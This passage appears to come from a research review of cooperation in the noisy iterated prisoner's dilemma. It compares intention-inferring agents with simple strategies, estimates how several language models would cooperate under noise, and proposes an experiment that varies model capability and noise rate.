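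Inferring intentions helped agents against tit-for-tat at every noise rate. When agents played copies of themselves, it helped at ε = 0.05, but the advantage had disappeared by ε = 0.10. At ε = 0.15, mutual cooperation between the inferring agents fell to 25%, compared with the 72% expected from two players who always intend to cooperate. The simpler agents declined gradually and, at ε = 0.15, earned more than the inferring agents.

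To see why, suppose Ann believes, before Ben moves, that he intends to cooperate with probability p. If she then sees a defection, an accident is the likelier explanation when pε > (1 − p)(1 − ε), which simplifies to

p > 1 − ε.

To forgive a single defection, Ann has to be more than 95% confident in Ben beforehand at ε = 0.05, but only more than 85% confident at ε = 0.15, because accidents are more common. However, Ann also plans ahead, and Ben's good intentions have to last for the whole period she considers. If p is 0.9 in each round, the chance that he intends to cooperate for seven rounds in a row is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Ann then concludes that he will probably turn hostile at some point, so she defects first.

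If Ben reasons in the same way, each player's retaliation lowers the other's estimate of them. This spiral can't start against TFT, because TFT has no beliefs about its opponent. A longer planning horizon helps an agent recognise individual accidents, but it also makes lasting cooperation look less likely.

Against WSLS, both kinds of agent learned to exploit the partner at any noise rate above zero. The inferring agent was more forgiving, so it started later and earned slightly less. Inference thus improved cooperation with TFT, destroyed it between copies at high noise, and delayed exploitation of WSLS. A study of language models that used only one kind of partner could easily miss these differences.

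### An illustration from published cooperation rates

We can estimate how noise might affect language models by combining their published cooperation rates with the formula for reactive strategies. The estimate is illustrative, since nobody has run these games.

Affonso's rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 correspond to the reactive strategy (0.685, 0.051). The rates Pal and colleagues published for Llama 3.3 70B also depend on the model's own last move, and averaging over that move gives roughly (0.99, 0.41).

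Suppose each model plays a copy of itself for ten rounds and intends to cooperate in the first. The table shows its intended cooperation.

| Model | Ten-round average, ε = 0 | Ten-round average, ε = 0.05 | Tenth round, ε = 0 | Tenth round, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 38% | 15% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 94% | 98% | 92% |

Noise lowers Llama's cooperation slightly and raises Haiku's. Two copies of Haiku soon stop cooperating even without noise. From then on, most flipped moves turn a defection into cooperation, and the other copy often cooperates in response.

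Haiku's steep decline is probably unrealistic, because its rates combine several games and many opponents. If Haiku always reciprocated in 68.5% of games and never in the rest, the combined rate would be the same, but cooperation between copies would settle at roughly 70% instead of falling to 15%. Opponents matter too, since a model that has just seen several defections in a row may be less likely to reciprocate the next cooperative move than a model that has seen none.

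Pal and colleagues held the game fixed and reported cooperation rates after each outcome of the previous round, which allows a better calculation for their five models. Without noise, all five would cooperate in every round if they began by cooperating. The next table shows their intended cooperation at ε = 0.05.

| Model | Ten-round average | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 90% |
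| GPT-5 | 90% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 40% |

(The GPT-5 figures assume that it always cooperates after mutual defection, as both WSLS and Forgiver do.)

The ranking doesn't follow the models' general capability. Llama 3.3 ranks above GPT-5, a much stronger model. GPT-4o ranks last because its answers resemble a one-round version of GRIM, but the strategies it wrote for Willis and colleagues held up fairly well at twice this noise level. So the same model can look fragile or robust depending on whether researchers ask it for single moves or a whole strategy.

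Being told that moves can go wrong would probably change a model's responses, and even the second table does not account for this. People at Harvard became much more lenient when the computer introduced errors, and GPT-4 returned to cooperation after Akata and colleagues told it that players sometimes make mistakes.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether more capable models cooperate more under noise, researchers would need to vary capability and noise in the same experiment. Payne and Alloui-Cros used a similar design in the tournaments where they varied the models' generation and the chance of a match ending. They ran seven tournaments in all and collected almost 32,000 decisions. A new experiment could vary the noise rate instead of the chance of ending and use more than two levels of each factor.

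A study would need at least three capability levels to show a trend. These should come from one family of models with similar training, or from one model with different amounts of reasoning. The study could first test how well each version finds best replies and follows a fixed rule, then check whether either score predicts what happens under noise.

The noise rate ε could be set to 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Several values are necessary because the effect of an ability can reverse as noise rises, as it did for Mahadew and Shock's agents. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.95, cooperation could be an equilibrium at all four rates, so if cooperation were low, it would not simply be because the models saw that it could not be sustained. The prompt should state both ε and δ, and each model should be told when its own move has flipped but not when its partner's has.

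The software should store every chosen move before flipping it, and store unreadable replies separately. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, a reply counted as a defection if the software could not interpret it after three attempts. The researchers kept such cases to at most 2% of decisions, but a rule like this adds its own one-sided execution error, which would affect less reliable models more.

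Each version should play against copies of itself and against every other version. Games between copies would show whether capable models repair mistakes better when both sides have the same ability. Games between different versions would show whether the stronger side takes advantage of the weaker one. A few partners with fixed strategies, especially ALLC and GTFT, would help to interpret the results, since the model that Das and Dube studied began to defect once it recognised a partner that always cooperated.

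If capability mainly improves repair, stronger models should lose less intended cooperation as ε rises, and the difference should appear in the rounds just after an accident. If it mainly improves exploitation, stronger models should choose to defect after mutual cooperation more often when the defection could pass for an accident. They should then earn more against weaker partners, and those partners should earn less. Capability could also do both, improving repair in equal games and exploitation in unequal ones.

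The experiment could be fairly small. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.95, a player in a cooperative pair sees about one lone defection by its partner per game. Measuring how often a model forgives such a defection, to within 10 percentage points, takes about 100 observations. This requires 50 games for each pair of copies, since both players provide observations, and 100 for each unequal pair. With three capability levels and four noise rates, the total is 1,800 games, or about 72,000 decisions, which is less than a tenth of the number Affonso collected.

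Models that seldom cooperate would need more games, because they would rarely reach the situation being studied. Researchers could add to the data by choosing a past outcome, presenting it to the model and asking for its next move. *From Apology to Action* (2026) uses this method to study whether models apologise after a given outcome in the prisoner's dilemma and whether they then cooperate. Researchers should also repeat part of the experiment with several versions of the prompt, because changes in wording can greatly affect cooperation.
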